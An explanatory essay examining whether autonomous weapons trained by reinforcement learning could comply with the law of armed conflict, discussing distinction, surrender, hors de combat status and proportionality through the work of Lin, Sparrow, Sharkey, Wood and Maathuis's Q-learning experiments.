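# Can Machines Without Moral Faculties Follow the Rules of War Through Rewards and Penalties?

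## The rules of war and what it means to train by reward

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lin, Bekey and Abney noted in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008) that the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, already seemed to fire without human approval. A missile closing on a ship is easy to identify, but choosing targets is harder for a weapon that operates among people. Its use must comply with the law of armed conflict, the legal rules on conduct in war. Lawyers also call this international humanitarian law. An older term, *jus in bello*, also covers the moral rules on conduct in war.

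One way to keep a machine within the rules of war is to score its choices during training, giving it points for attacking a lawful target and a penalty for harming a civilian. Any judgement of this method has to start from the rules themselves.

### The legal rules

The central treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977).

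Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51(2), civilians may never be the object of attack. Combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a bridge can be a lawful target one day and a civilian object the next. Article 51(4) also bans attacks with any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

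Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption to sites such as houses, schools and places of worship.

Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins a firefight becomes a lawful target until the participation ends. Combatants can gain protection under Article 41, which forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection holds only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.

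An attack on a military objective can be lawful even if it foreseeably kills civilians nearby, but it must satisfy the rule of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio or unit of measurement. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of dead alone does not determine whether an attack was lawful.

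Article 57 adds duties of precaution, which still bind an attacker when the enemy hides behind civilians. These duties are clearest in their customary version, which Henckaerts set out in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (2005), based on a large Red Cross study of state practice. Each party must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and assess in advance whether that harm would be excessive. It must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective or the harm would be excessive. It must also give effective warning where circumstances permit, and where several targets would yield a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

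Customary law matters because the treaty does not bind every state. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law applies to these states too. Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's project on customary law, explained in remarks reported by the Charity & Security Network that a state need not formally accept a customary rule to be bound by it, provided the practice behind the rule is widespread, representative and virtually uniform. Most of the rules above have a customary counterpart.

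| Rule | Article of Protocol I | Customary rule in Henckaerts's list | Where the customary rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52 | 1 and 7 | International and internal conflicts |
| Civilian status presumed in doubt | 50(1) | None among the rules on distinction | – |
| Direct participation | 51(3) | 6 | International and internal conflicts |
| *Hors de combat* | 41 | 47 | International and internal conflicts |
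| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | 14 | International and internal conflicts |
| Precautions | 57 | 15 to 21 | Both, though only "arguably" in internal conflicts for rule 21, on choosing the least harmful target |

Because of the empty entry, a reviewer working for a state outside the Protocol cannot take the presumption of civilian status from this list as binding custom, although it is among the rules a designer might most want to build in. The treaty and the customary rule also differ, to a smaller degree, in how they protect people who are out of the fight. The ICRC text of Article 41 covers anyone whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* and anyone who "should be recognized" as such in the circumstances. The customary rule in Henckaerts mentions only persons "who are recognized". Under the treaty's wording, attackers are not excused for failing to notice a surrender they should have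 noticed.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Anyone reviewing a weapon trained by reward has to understand what the training does.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher total scores. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is always in some *state*, which includes its position in the room, its battery charge and the dirt its sensors register. It has a set of *actions*, such as moving, cleaning or returning to the dock. After each action it receives a *reward*, which might be +1 for cleaning a patch of floor and −10 for running out of battery away from the dock. A negative reward is a penalty.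 The designers, not the robot, write the scoring rule.

Training changes the robot's *policy*, the rule that links states to actions. The policy may start out close to random. The robot then runs through the task many times, often in simulation, while the learning algorithm estimates which actions in which states led to higher total reward and makes those actions more likely. If the robot learns to go to the dock when its battery is low, it does so because runs that ended with a flat battery scored badly, not because a programmer wrote that rule.

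Totals depend on one further number, the *discount factor*, usually written γ (gamma) and set between 0 and 1. It fixes how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose the robot's battery has charge for three more patches. If it carries on cleaning, its next four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −10. If it docks first, they are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, carrying on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 7.29, or −4.58, and docking is worth about 1.54, so training favours docking. With γ at 0.3, carrying on is worth 1.12 and docking about 0.12, so training favours running the battery flat. The penalty is −10 in both cases. To predict what a system will learn from a penalty, one therefore has to know its size, how far off it is, how heavily the future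 counts, and what the system could gain in the meantime.

If a weapon were trained by reward, the state would be the information from its sensors, maps and messages, and the actions would include firing and holding fire. The rules of war would be represented in the reward, where a civilian's death would add a negative number to the total.

### What "moral faculties" means

That last sentence makes many people uneasy, and they often explain why by saying that the machine has no moral faculties. The phrase covers several capacities that need not go together. A soldier with moral faculties can grasp reasons, so he knows that he must spare a man with his hands up and understands why. He has emotions that bear on what he does, such as compassion before the act and guilt after it. He is also answerable, meaning that others can call him to account, blame him and punish him.

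Reinforcement learning as just described supplies none of these. A penalty in training is punishment in name only. Lin and colleagues argue that only a moral agent can be punished. Without one there can be harm but no guilt, and correcting a machine only repairs a fault, where correcting a person could reform them. They allow that training and learning in machines might one day fulfil some aspects of reform and deterrence. For now, they treat the robot as a tool and hold responsible the commanding officer who chose to use it, or the programmer or manufacturer if a hidden defect caused the harm. They are answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, and that using it was therefore immoral.

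The missing faculties could matter in two ways. Lin and colleagues describe emotions, social skills and consciousness as ways people get information they need for ethical choices. For example, a person with a feel for other people's intentions can see that a figure is terrified and not attacking. On this account, a machine without the faculty is at a practical disadvantage, and some other mechanism might make up for it. On the alternative view, acting morally consists partly in having these faculties, so no substitute would do, however well the machine behaved.

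A robot's lack of emotions can also be an advantage. Fear, stress and the wish to avenge dead comrades contribute to some war crimes, and Lin and colleagues say a robot's freedom from them is one of the main arguments for using robots. They add that a machine with no stake in its own survival could more easily take risks to spare civilians. However, these claims are about what a well-designed robot would do, and in 2008 no one had built such a robot to test them.

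### The 2008 proposal: law as a stand-in for morality

Lin, Bekey and Abney, at California Polytechnic State University, wrote their study with funding from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research and presented it as a preliminary investigation. They reasoned that engineers are good at meeting clear specifications, but that nobody has one for moral behaviour in general. Because armed forces already work under treaties and military codes, the three proposed programming a robot with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are military authorities' directives on when and with what restraint their forces may fight. The robot would obey these rules steadfastly, "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality".

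They gave several reasons for using the proxy. It avoids disputes among ethical theories, including whether general moral principles exist at all. It also avoids having to settle how law relates to morality, since in war the line between legal and illegal can reasonably approximate the line between right and wrong. The rules are written down, which should make programming easier, at least in theory. Early military robots would have narrow tasks, such as patrolling a border, and would not need a complete ethics. The proxy was meant as an interim solution, because the robotics of the time could not accommodate any full ethical theory.

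They also required only that the machine commit fewer violations than human soldiers do, which they thought was a low standard. That may be a sensible aim for policy, but the Protocol sets a different test. Articles 48 to 51 contain no clause that excuses an attack on civilians because soldiers would have carried out more such attacks.

Lin and colleagues write, when recommending the proxy, that the laws of war and rules of engagement make clear which actions are legal, but they later concede that these rules leave much room for vague or contradictory instructions. They ask whether a force may kill one high-ranking combatant at the cost of five civilians, note that a robot may need specific numbers to decide, and acknowledge that no one has precisely quantified the matter. Their account of proportionality also shows how easily a rule can change when it is turned into a program. They suggest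 that a robot could compute the minimal force necessary for military success. The treaty rule requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so an attack can use the least force needed to succeed and still be unlawful because the advantage did not justify the civilian deaths. Their study includes this comparison under a separate heading, the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle on harm that one foresees without intending it. A programmer who worked only from the passage on proportionality would build in the wrong rule.

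The paper also raised doubts about both of the obvious ways to build such a robot. The first, which it called a top-down approach, is to program in the rules and have the machine apply them. Programmers cannot foresee every situation, and a machine that rigidly follows rules may do something terrible in one they missed. Rules can also conflict, and applying them requires understanding the scene. For example, a robot that must prevent harm to people has to know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded fighter is not attacking him.

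The second way is bottom-up. The designers place the machine in varied situations, reward praiseworthy behaviour, and let it learn by trial and error. Lin and colleagues raise four worries about this approach. First, such learning works best with one clear goal and is less reliable when there are several goals or the information is confusing or incomplete. Second, a machine in a new situation has no general rule to apply beyond what its experience has taught it. Third, the patterns that neural networks learn do not explain why the system chose an action. Fourth, somebody has to define the score, and selecting for the "most moral" machine requires a measure of morality that is not circular and that a computer can calculate. They also thought the learning techniques of 2008 too rudimentary. That judgement is now out of date, but the worry about defining the score remains because better algorithms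 do not settle what to measure.

They preferred a hybrid design in which the laws of war and the rules of engagement are goals that the machine cannot overwrite, while it learns better ways to reach them. They wanted such a robot to enter only situations that suited its limited character.

Training with legal penalties resembles this hybrid but gives the law a different role. In the 2008 design, the law stays outside the part of the program that learning can revise. It works much like a constraint, which blocks an action whatever reward the action would bring. In pure reward training, the law supplies the scores, and the machine enters the field with a policy shaped by them. Nothing in that policy need correspond to Article 51. By the authors' own classification, reward training is a bottom-up method, because it uses the theory to specify the task and leaves the machine's control structure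 to learning. Their doubts about trial and error therefore apply to it directly. The law does provide at least part of an answer to the problem of the missing measure.

### Two questions

The claim that rewards and penalties can make a weapon lawful raises two questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones. The first is whether reward training can produce behaviour that follows the rules across the situations in which a force would use the weapon. This is an engineering question, and the relevant evidence includes experiments, failure rates and the details of the scoring. The answer may differ from one rule to another, because a flat ban on attacking the wounded and a comparison of civilian harm with military advantage are very different things to turn into numbers.

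The second question is whether conforming to a rule is enough, since a machine can do so without accepting or understanding the rule. The answer depends on whether the law requires human judgement as well as a lawful outcome, and on whether people have a moral claim that whoever decides to kill them be capable of weighing what that means. Even perfect test results cannot settle these issues. A legal reviewer who finds that the weapon does not conform need not consider the second question, because Articles 48 and 51 already rule out its use.

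## The facts and judgements the rules turn on

To penalise a weapon for harming a civilian, the scorer must first establish that the person hit was a civilian. This is easy in a simulation, because the designers put the civilians there and the scoring program has a list of them. In the field there is no such list, and the weapon's policy can respond only to differences that appear in its sensor readings or in what its operators have told it. If a soldier who is surrendering and a soldier who is crawling to better cover produce the same readings, a heavier penalty may lead the weapon to hold fire on both rather than shoot at both, but no penalty can train it to tell them apart.

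In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) says distinction requires observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. For example, a camera that picks up a shape under some trees observes it, and software that classifies the shape as a man with a rifle recognises it. Deciding whether he is an insurgent or a farmer guarding his goats takes judgement. Winter thought machines might already surpass people at observation and recognition but remained far behind at judgement, and concluded that using autonomous weapons built with 2020 technology would be unlawful.

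Both findings should be treated with caution. Winter's references include an evaluation of AI in breast cancer screening and a commercial scanner for hidden weapons, and neither task involves telling fighters from civilians. The finding about judgement concerns the machines of 2020, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The division between facts and judgements is still useful because some targets require much more judgement than others.

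### Radars, tanks and other objects

Military equipment is the easiest case because many of its identifying features are physical. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, lists missiles that lock onto radio signals, anti-tank weapons that find armoured vehicles by radar, and anti-missile systems that identify targets by speed and heading. Even Sparrow (2015), a sceptic, granted in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that existing systems could tell a tank from a civilian car or truck, and that every ship has its own acoustic profile.

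Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, used the Israeli Harpy to show what such recognition leaves out. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. When it detects a radar signal, it checks a database for whether the radar is friendly, and if not, it dives onto the radar. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

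The example combines two problems that the law treats separately. If the radar on the roof is civilian, the weapon has struck a civilian object, which is a problem of distinction. Wood accepts that anti-radar missiles may home in on civilian radar stations. If an army has put an air-defence radar on the roof, the radar is a military objective, but the weapon has no information about how many children are underneath it, which matters for proportionality and precautions. A finer reading of the signal might show whether the radar is military, but the designers would need another source of information, such as a map or a camera, to detect the school, and a scoring rule that takes account of it.

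Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of a heavy vehicle, and Wood notes that they may strike construction or farm machinery. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults, so a van's shape is weak evidence of its use. The treaty definition of a military objective also requires that destroying the object bring a definite military advantage at the time, which no sensor on the weapon can measure.

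### Soldiers in uniform

In wars between regular armies, soldiers wear uniforms, so a weapon has to recognise the enemy's uniform about as well as a human soldier could in a similar situation. Wood says machines can already do this. The two sources he cites for this are from 2016 and 2020, and he gives no error rate. A legal reviewer would want newer measurements made with the weapon's own sensors.

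The reviewer would also have to ask what those measurements covered. Wood's earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), criticised opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The criticism applies equally to anyone who cites an impressive score in the same way. A system might recognise soldiers well in clear photographs taken in the open, but badly when the same soldiers are lying in mud, half hidden by a wall, and filmed from a moving drone at dusk. A high score on uniforms would also be no evidence that the system can recognise a surrender.

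Sparrow suggests instead that a machine could identify enemy troops by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Sensors can detect both, but together they indicate only an armed person, who could be one of the attacker's own soldiers or a civilian carrying a gun for protection. Sparrow adds that the machine must also detect any civilians near the troops to avoid excessive harm to them. Some people in uniform, including medical personnel and chaplains, are also protected.

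### Civilians who take up arms

In many wars, fighters wear no uniforms that a machine could recognise. Sharkey had such wars particularly in mind when he argued that robots lack three components needed to comply with the rule of distinction.

Sharkey described three things a machine would need to tell civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might show that something was a human being, but not much else, and pointed out that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The second is a usable definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full detail, like a recipe, but nobody has defined a civilian that way. According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is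 not a combatant. The third is battlefield awareness, or common-sense reasoning about what is going on. He suspected that no computer could match people at this, though he did not rule it out.

Winter's assessment from eight years later suggests that the argument about sensing is the most outdated. The argument about definitions depends on programmers writing the rules by hand. A system that learns does not need a written definition of a civilian, because it can learn from labelled examples or from scores. But whoever supplies the labels or scores must know who was a civilian, so the problem of definition passes from the programmer to that person. Sharkey explicitly presented the doubt about common sense as a suspicion, and only tests on current systems could show how much of it still holds.

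The hardest thing to label is direct participation in hostilities. Wood thinks a machine can often detect it by checking whether people are armed and using their weapons in a way that permits attacking them, for instance by pointing them at friendly troops. He admits that other forms are hard to see. Keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a fighting unit and laying a roadside bomb can all count. A man telephoning a mortar crew looks the same on camera as a man telephoning his brother, because the difference lies in what he is saying and why.

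A civilian who takes part in the fighting regains protection when that participation ends, so the machine has to keep track of the person and judge whether they have stopped or only paused. Yet Wood notes that members of an organised armed group who regularly fight for it are lawful targets at any time. An unarmed man asleep in his house may therefore be a lawful target while his armed neighbour is not. The difference is the role each has played over previous weeks, which the machine could learn only from intelligence about the group.

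Suchman (2017), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues that such difficulties are to be expected because military rules, unlike rules in the algorithmic sense, always need interpreting in relation to a specific situation. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges a further claim common among critics, that machines can never comply because they lack human understanding. Trained behaviour could in principle match good human interpretation without any understanding, but training would still require a large and varied set of situations in which competent people had already interpreted the rules.

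### Surrender

Sparrow asks whether a machine could recognise that an enemy had surrendered, setting aside the problem of telling soldiers from civilians. He sees no reason in principle why it could not, since people can, but he expected the problem to stay difficult for perhaps several decades. Seeing that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands is harder than recognising that he is a soldier, because the machine has to follow what he is doing.

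The signals also vary between countries and kinds of military unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, and he intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make his wish so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Under the right conditions, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender and turns him from a lawful target into a protected person.

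Soldiers can also fake a surrender to gain an advantage, which is legally a form of perfidy. Troops could exploit a weapon that always spared people with raised hands by raising theirs, waiting for it to leave and then fighting again. Sparrow points out that even troops who surrendered honestly to a machine that cannot take prisoners would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no manned unit came to collect them. Armies that noticed this might come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

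Wood replies that the law does not require anyone to read minds, because the Protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. The person surrendering must therefore make that intention clear. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol lists accepted signs, such as laying down arms and raising the hands, hoisting a white flag or saying so. Real surrender also involves acts that remove the ability to do harm, and someone who waves a white flag while shooting is not automatically protected. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise these patterns and that some existing systems already do. However, his evidence is two reports from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, and he writes in a note only that people claim these guns can recognise several signs of surrender.

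Wood has the better argument on the legal point. Surrender is a public act, and a scorer can penalise firing on anyone who gives a listed signal without modelling that person's mind. The list of signals still has to be agreed. Wood, following the Red Cross commentary, says that an aircraft can surrender by waggling its wings, while Sparrow says that no widely agreed method exists in air-to-air combat. If specialists disagree about this, a designer cannot simply look up the answer. Feigned surrender is a problem mainly for the force that uses the weapon. That force can have the weapon spare everyone who gives the signal, and accept that some of them will fight again.

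Sparrow describes several standards for how often a machine may misjudge whether an enemy has surrendered. The lowest, which is close to what Lin and colleagues required in 2008, is the actual record of human soldiers, who are sometimes careless. A higher one is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. The highest is near-perfect accuracy, on the ground that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked. Sparrow does not choose among them, but the claim that a weapon recognises surrender "reliably" has no definite meaning without a chosen standard.

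He also examines ways to avoid the problem:

- A human could approve each attack. The weapon would then be useless where communications fail or events move too fast for people, and it would no longer be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.
- Designers could restrict the weapon to unmanned targets, to troops who are firing at that moment, or to the enemy's equipment, or they could arm it with "non-lethal" munitions. Some of these limits remove much of its military value, and others still put surrendered people at risk.
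- Every unit could carry a beacon that signals surrender. Insurgents are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender to a machine that recognised nothing else.
- Armed forces could use the weapon only in kinds of warfare where the signals are clear. Tank crews reverse the turret, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag.

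Sparrow thinks the last option the most promising, though it would greatly narrow the use of such weapons.

How long a weapon operates alone also matters. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes before it hits. If the target ship surrenders during that time, Sparrow regards its destruction as a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target when the torpedo was launched. He contrasts this with an undersea vehicle that hunts all military shipping over a wide area. No human has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered, which makes the machine's own ability to recognise surrender far more important.

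### The wounded and the powerless

A camera can detect that a man is bleeding, missing a limb or lying still. None of these signs settles the legal question of whether his injuries leave him unable to defend himself. A badly wounded man who keeps shooting is a lawful target, and a man lying still may be unconscious, dead or waiting to attack.

Wood stresses that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Soldiers clearing a trench can hear screams and see the people in front of them, while a pilot making repeated passes overhead can hardly tell who is wounded. He infers that a weapon's distance and sensors affect what its users should be able to recognise. He also holds that a weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it and excuse nobody. Otherwise, an army that bought weapons with poor sensors would seem to owe less to the wounded.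 He adds that a weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would breach the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Its users would have to give it some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or use it in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as for a single strike.

Whether a person is *hors de combat* may depend on the opposing force rather than on the person's own condition. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, start from the treaty's protection of anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". They imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the First Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt the tanks, and, as far as the crews can tell, no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that these men are *hors de combat*, although they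 are healthy and armed and have not surrendered, because they have no power to affect the fight. If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same platoon becomes a lawful target, because its rifles can kill the infantry.

The same reasoning applies to an autonomous drone. An armed company may be powerless against a drone that passes over it on the way to a target elsewhere, and so protected. But if the drone is covering a team on the ground, the company threatens the team and the drone may attack it. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard can work in all situations, even for one type of weapon. Commanders must be able to change the targeting rules quickly, for example when control of a city district changes hands. A policy fixed in training months earlier could follow such changes only if it took them as an input.

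The two authors accept that people can reasonably disagree about the platoon, and Wood appears to have changed his mind about this reading of the treaty. In a note to the 2026 article he calls the broad view "arguably incorrect", because an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can choose to go on fighting however strong the opposing force is. The obstacle here is mainly legal rather than technical. A weapon that knows where friendly troops are could learn to treat the platoon differently in the two cases, but lawyers would first have to settle whether firing on the isolated platoon is lawful before the scorer could decide whether to give it points or a penalty.

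### Whether the harm is excessive

Sharkey separates an easy part of the proportionality comparison from a hard part. The easy part is reducing civilian harm by choosing and aiming the right weapon. The US military already used software called "bugsplat" for this. In his example, an attack near a school with 200 children might kill 50 instead of all of them because the software recommended a different munition. The hard part is deciding whether to attack there at all. Sharkey calls this a qualitative and subjective human decision, and wants accountable commanders to make it.

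Part of the difficulty is still factual. Somebody has to estimate how many civilians are in a building and how far the blast will reach, and sensors and records can help. Military advantage is harder to observe because it depends on the attacker's plans. Wood gives the example of the bridge at Remagen, which mattered enormously to the Allies because they needed an intact crossing over the Rhine to advance quickly into Germany. A camera would have shown a bridge like many others. Even if the estimates of harm and advantage were perfect, no measurement could determine how many civilian lives the advantage can justify.

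When designers choose the numbers in a reward function, they fix how many civilian deaths a military target is worth, even if they never discussed the question. Suppose that destroying a command centre earns 100 points and each civilian death subtracts 5. Leaving other rewards aside, training will favour the attack when the expected number of deaths is below twenty and discourage it when the number is above twenty.

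Wood does something similar openly in a hypothetical case about a command centre in a city. He supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, and says in a note that the figure is purely illustrative. He writes that putting precise values on harms and gains is notoriously contentious, but that military lawyers have to make some rough evaluation. That is a fair reply to the objection that the need for a valuation rules machines out, since people cannot avoid one either. But a lawyer values one target at one moment in a campaign, whereas a fixed reward sets the value for every attack of that kind. Designers could reduce this difference by having commanders enter the value of the target, or the limit on civilian deaths, before each mission. The commander would then make the value judgement, and the machine would estimate the harm and apply the limit.

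### How far the choice of setting helps

Wood's general reply to the recognition problem is that the law places duties on the people who fight, and critics are wrong to demand that the weapon itself meet them. A bomb cannot tell people apart, yet commanders may lawfully use it in some places and not in others, and he argues that the same holds for an autonomous weapon with crude recognition. He adds that the vast majority of autonomous weapons now in use or under development are for attacking equipment. Distinction therefore limits where, when and against what a force may use such weapons, but does not rule them out as a class. For example, an anti-tank weapon that cannot recognise a tractor may be acceptable in an empty desert but not during a harvest.

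This is persuasive against the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply. It also means that anyone certifying that a trained weapon complies with distinction would have to specify the targets, the place and the length of the mission.

Wood extends the argument with the example of a command centre that holds enemy soldiers and between five and ten civilians. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful. He also argues that, because the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians, dropping the bomb would be illegal unless an overriding military need ruled the drone out.

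Wood argues that only people can attack in the legal sense, in reply to the objection that the drone aims at civilians while the bomb kills those who happen to be near a target. On his view, the commander attacks the command centre with either weapon, and whatever the drone does afterwards is a process the commander started. He acknowledges that his central legal claim is controversial. Much of his argument depends on treating the whole mission as a single attack. If each shot counted as an attack, somebody would have to verify each target, and the cleaner with the mop would be the object of an attack.

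The dispute affects how designers should score the cleaner's death. If the death is incidental harm, they can weigh it against the value of the command centre. If it is an attack on a civilian, no military gain can make it lawful, and a scoring rule that lets the gain outweigh the death misstates the law.

The reply is weakest where fighters live among civilians and look like them. Wood concedes that telling the two apart will probably be practically impossible when no one is fighting, and says this is equally true for human soldiers. His solution is to hold fire until a person visibly takes part in hostilities. This rule is legally sound because it respects the presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. It also gives the scorer observable behaviour to assess.

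However, a weapon that attacks only people who are firing would be less useful militarily, because it would have to ignore most lookouts, couriers and bomb-layers. Sparrow predicts that enemy troops will quickly learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon comes near, which the law allows them to do. A force whose weapon sits idle for this reason will be tempted to let it act on weaker signs, such as carrying a gun, but in many civil wars ordinary civilians carry guns too.

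Even the visible signs need interpreting. A man pointing a rifle at someone in the street may be an insurgent, or a shopkeeper facing a looter. To tell which, the machine has to identify the other person, which is the recognition problem again. Wood thinks a weapon that fires only after positively identifying such acts would be unlikely to hit protected people, but he gives no measured error rate for this setting.

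At sea or in an empty desert, a commander can settle most of the relevant facts before launch by choosing where and when to use the weapon. In an inhabited town, people take up arms, lay them down, surrender and walk into the line of fire after launch, so the machine has to recognise these changes itself or hold its fire.

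## Turning a rule into a reward: two published experiments

The law sets no figure for how many civilian deaths a military target can justify, so anyone who trains a machine to judge proportionality has to get the correct answers elsewhere. Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, got them from experts. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Maathuis trained an agent (the learning program in reinforcement learning) to label descriptions of attacks as proportional or disproportional. In a companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis trained two other kinds of agent on the same task.

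None of these agents controls a weapon. Maathuis offers them as tools to help people choose targets, but also describes Q-learning as a promising route to autonomous systems that respect legal and moral limits. The results appear to support this view, since two of the three methods eventually gave the experts' answer every time.

### The 54 states

The agent receives four pieces of information about an attack: injury to civilians (low, medium or high), loss of civilian life (low, medium or high), damage to civilian objects (yes or no) and military advantage (low, medium or high). Each of the 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible combinations is a state.

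At each step the program draws one of the 54 states with equal probability, and the agent answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It receives +10 if its answer matches the expert rule for that state and −10 otherwise.

Maathuis ran two versions of the experiment, one that counted only physical injury and one that also counted psychological harm. Both have 54 states, because injury has three levels in each, but the experts' answer differs between versions for some states.

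### One state, step by step

Q-learning keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each answer. Every entry is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from giving that answer in that state, and all entries start at zero. After each answer, the program adjusts one entry:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. For physical harm, Maathuis set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. The agent usually gives the answer with the higher value, but one time in ten it picks at random so that it keeps trying both answers.

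The Q-learning paper does not print the expert rules. However, Maathuis, in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), gives one row of a rule table with the same four attributes. In that row, low injury, medium loss of life, damage to civilian objects and low military advantage make an attack disproportional. Suppose the Q-learning agent meets this state at the very start and answers "proportional". It receives −10. The values in the next state are still zero, so the entry becomes

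0 + 0.1 × (−10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −1

The next time this state comes up, "disproportional" stands at 0 and "proportional" at −1, so the agent will normally choose "disproportional". It then receives +10. If the best value in the following state has by now risen to 2, the entry becomes

0 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 2 − 0) = 1.18

One mistake and one correct answer have been enough to make the agent prefer the expert's label.

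If training goes on long enough and every update includes the value of a next state, the values settle at fixed levels. A correct answer earns 10 and leads to another state with the same best value, so that value V satisfies V = 10 + 0.9V, which gives 100. A wrong answer earns −10 but leads to a state with the same best value, so it settles at −10 + 0.9 × 100, or 80. Because the wrong answer also ends up with a large positive value, anyone inspecting the table has to compare the two entries in each row and ignore their signs.

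The difference is 20 in every row. Maathuis suggests watching this gap during training, because a narrow one may mean that the agent has not learned enough. The gap is useful for that, but it does not measure legal doubt. The scorer gives the same 10 points for an obvious massacre as for an attack lawyers would disagree about, so both have the same gap.

### The results

The companion paper also used two other methods, SARSA and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). SARSA keeps the same kind of table as Q-learning but updates it using the value of the answer the agent actually gives in the next state, rather than the value of the best available answer. PPO stores the probability of giving each answer in each state. If an answer brings more reward than predicted for that state, the program makes that answer more likely, but it limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

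| Method | Harm counted | Total reward per episode once stable | Episodes until stable | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Physical | +45 to +55 | About 100 | 100% |
| Q-learning | Physical and psychological | +40 to +50 | About 200 | 100% |
| SARSA | Physical | +48 | About 100 | About 44% |
| SARSA | Physical and psychological | – | About 200 | About 41% |
| PPO | Physical | +52 | About 600 | 100% |
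| PPO | Physical and psychological | About +50 | About 800 | 100% |

In the Q-learning experiment, the experts classed 20 states as disproportional and 34 as proportional when only physical harm counted, and 22 and 32 when psychological harm was included. The agent labelled all 54 states correctly in both versions, but for the second, Maathuis tried several settings and kept the best, a learning rate of 0.01 with random answers one time in five.

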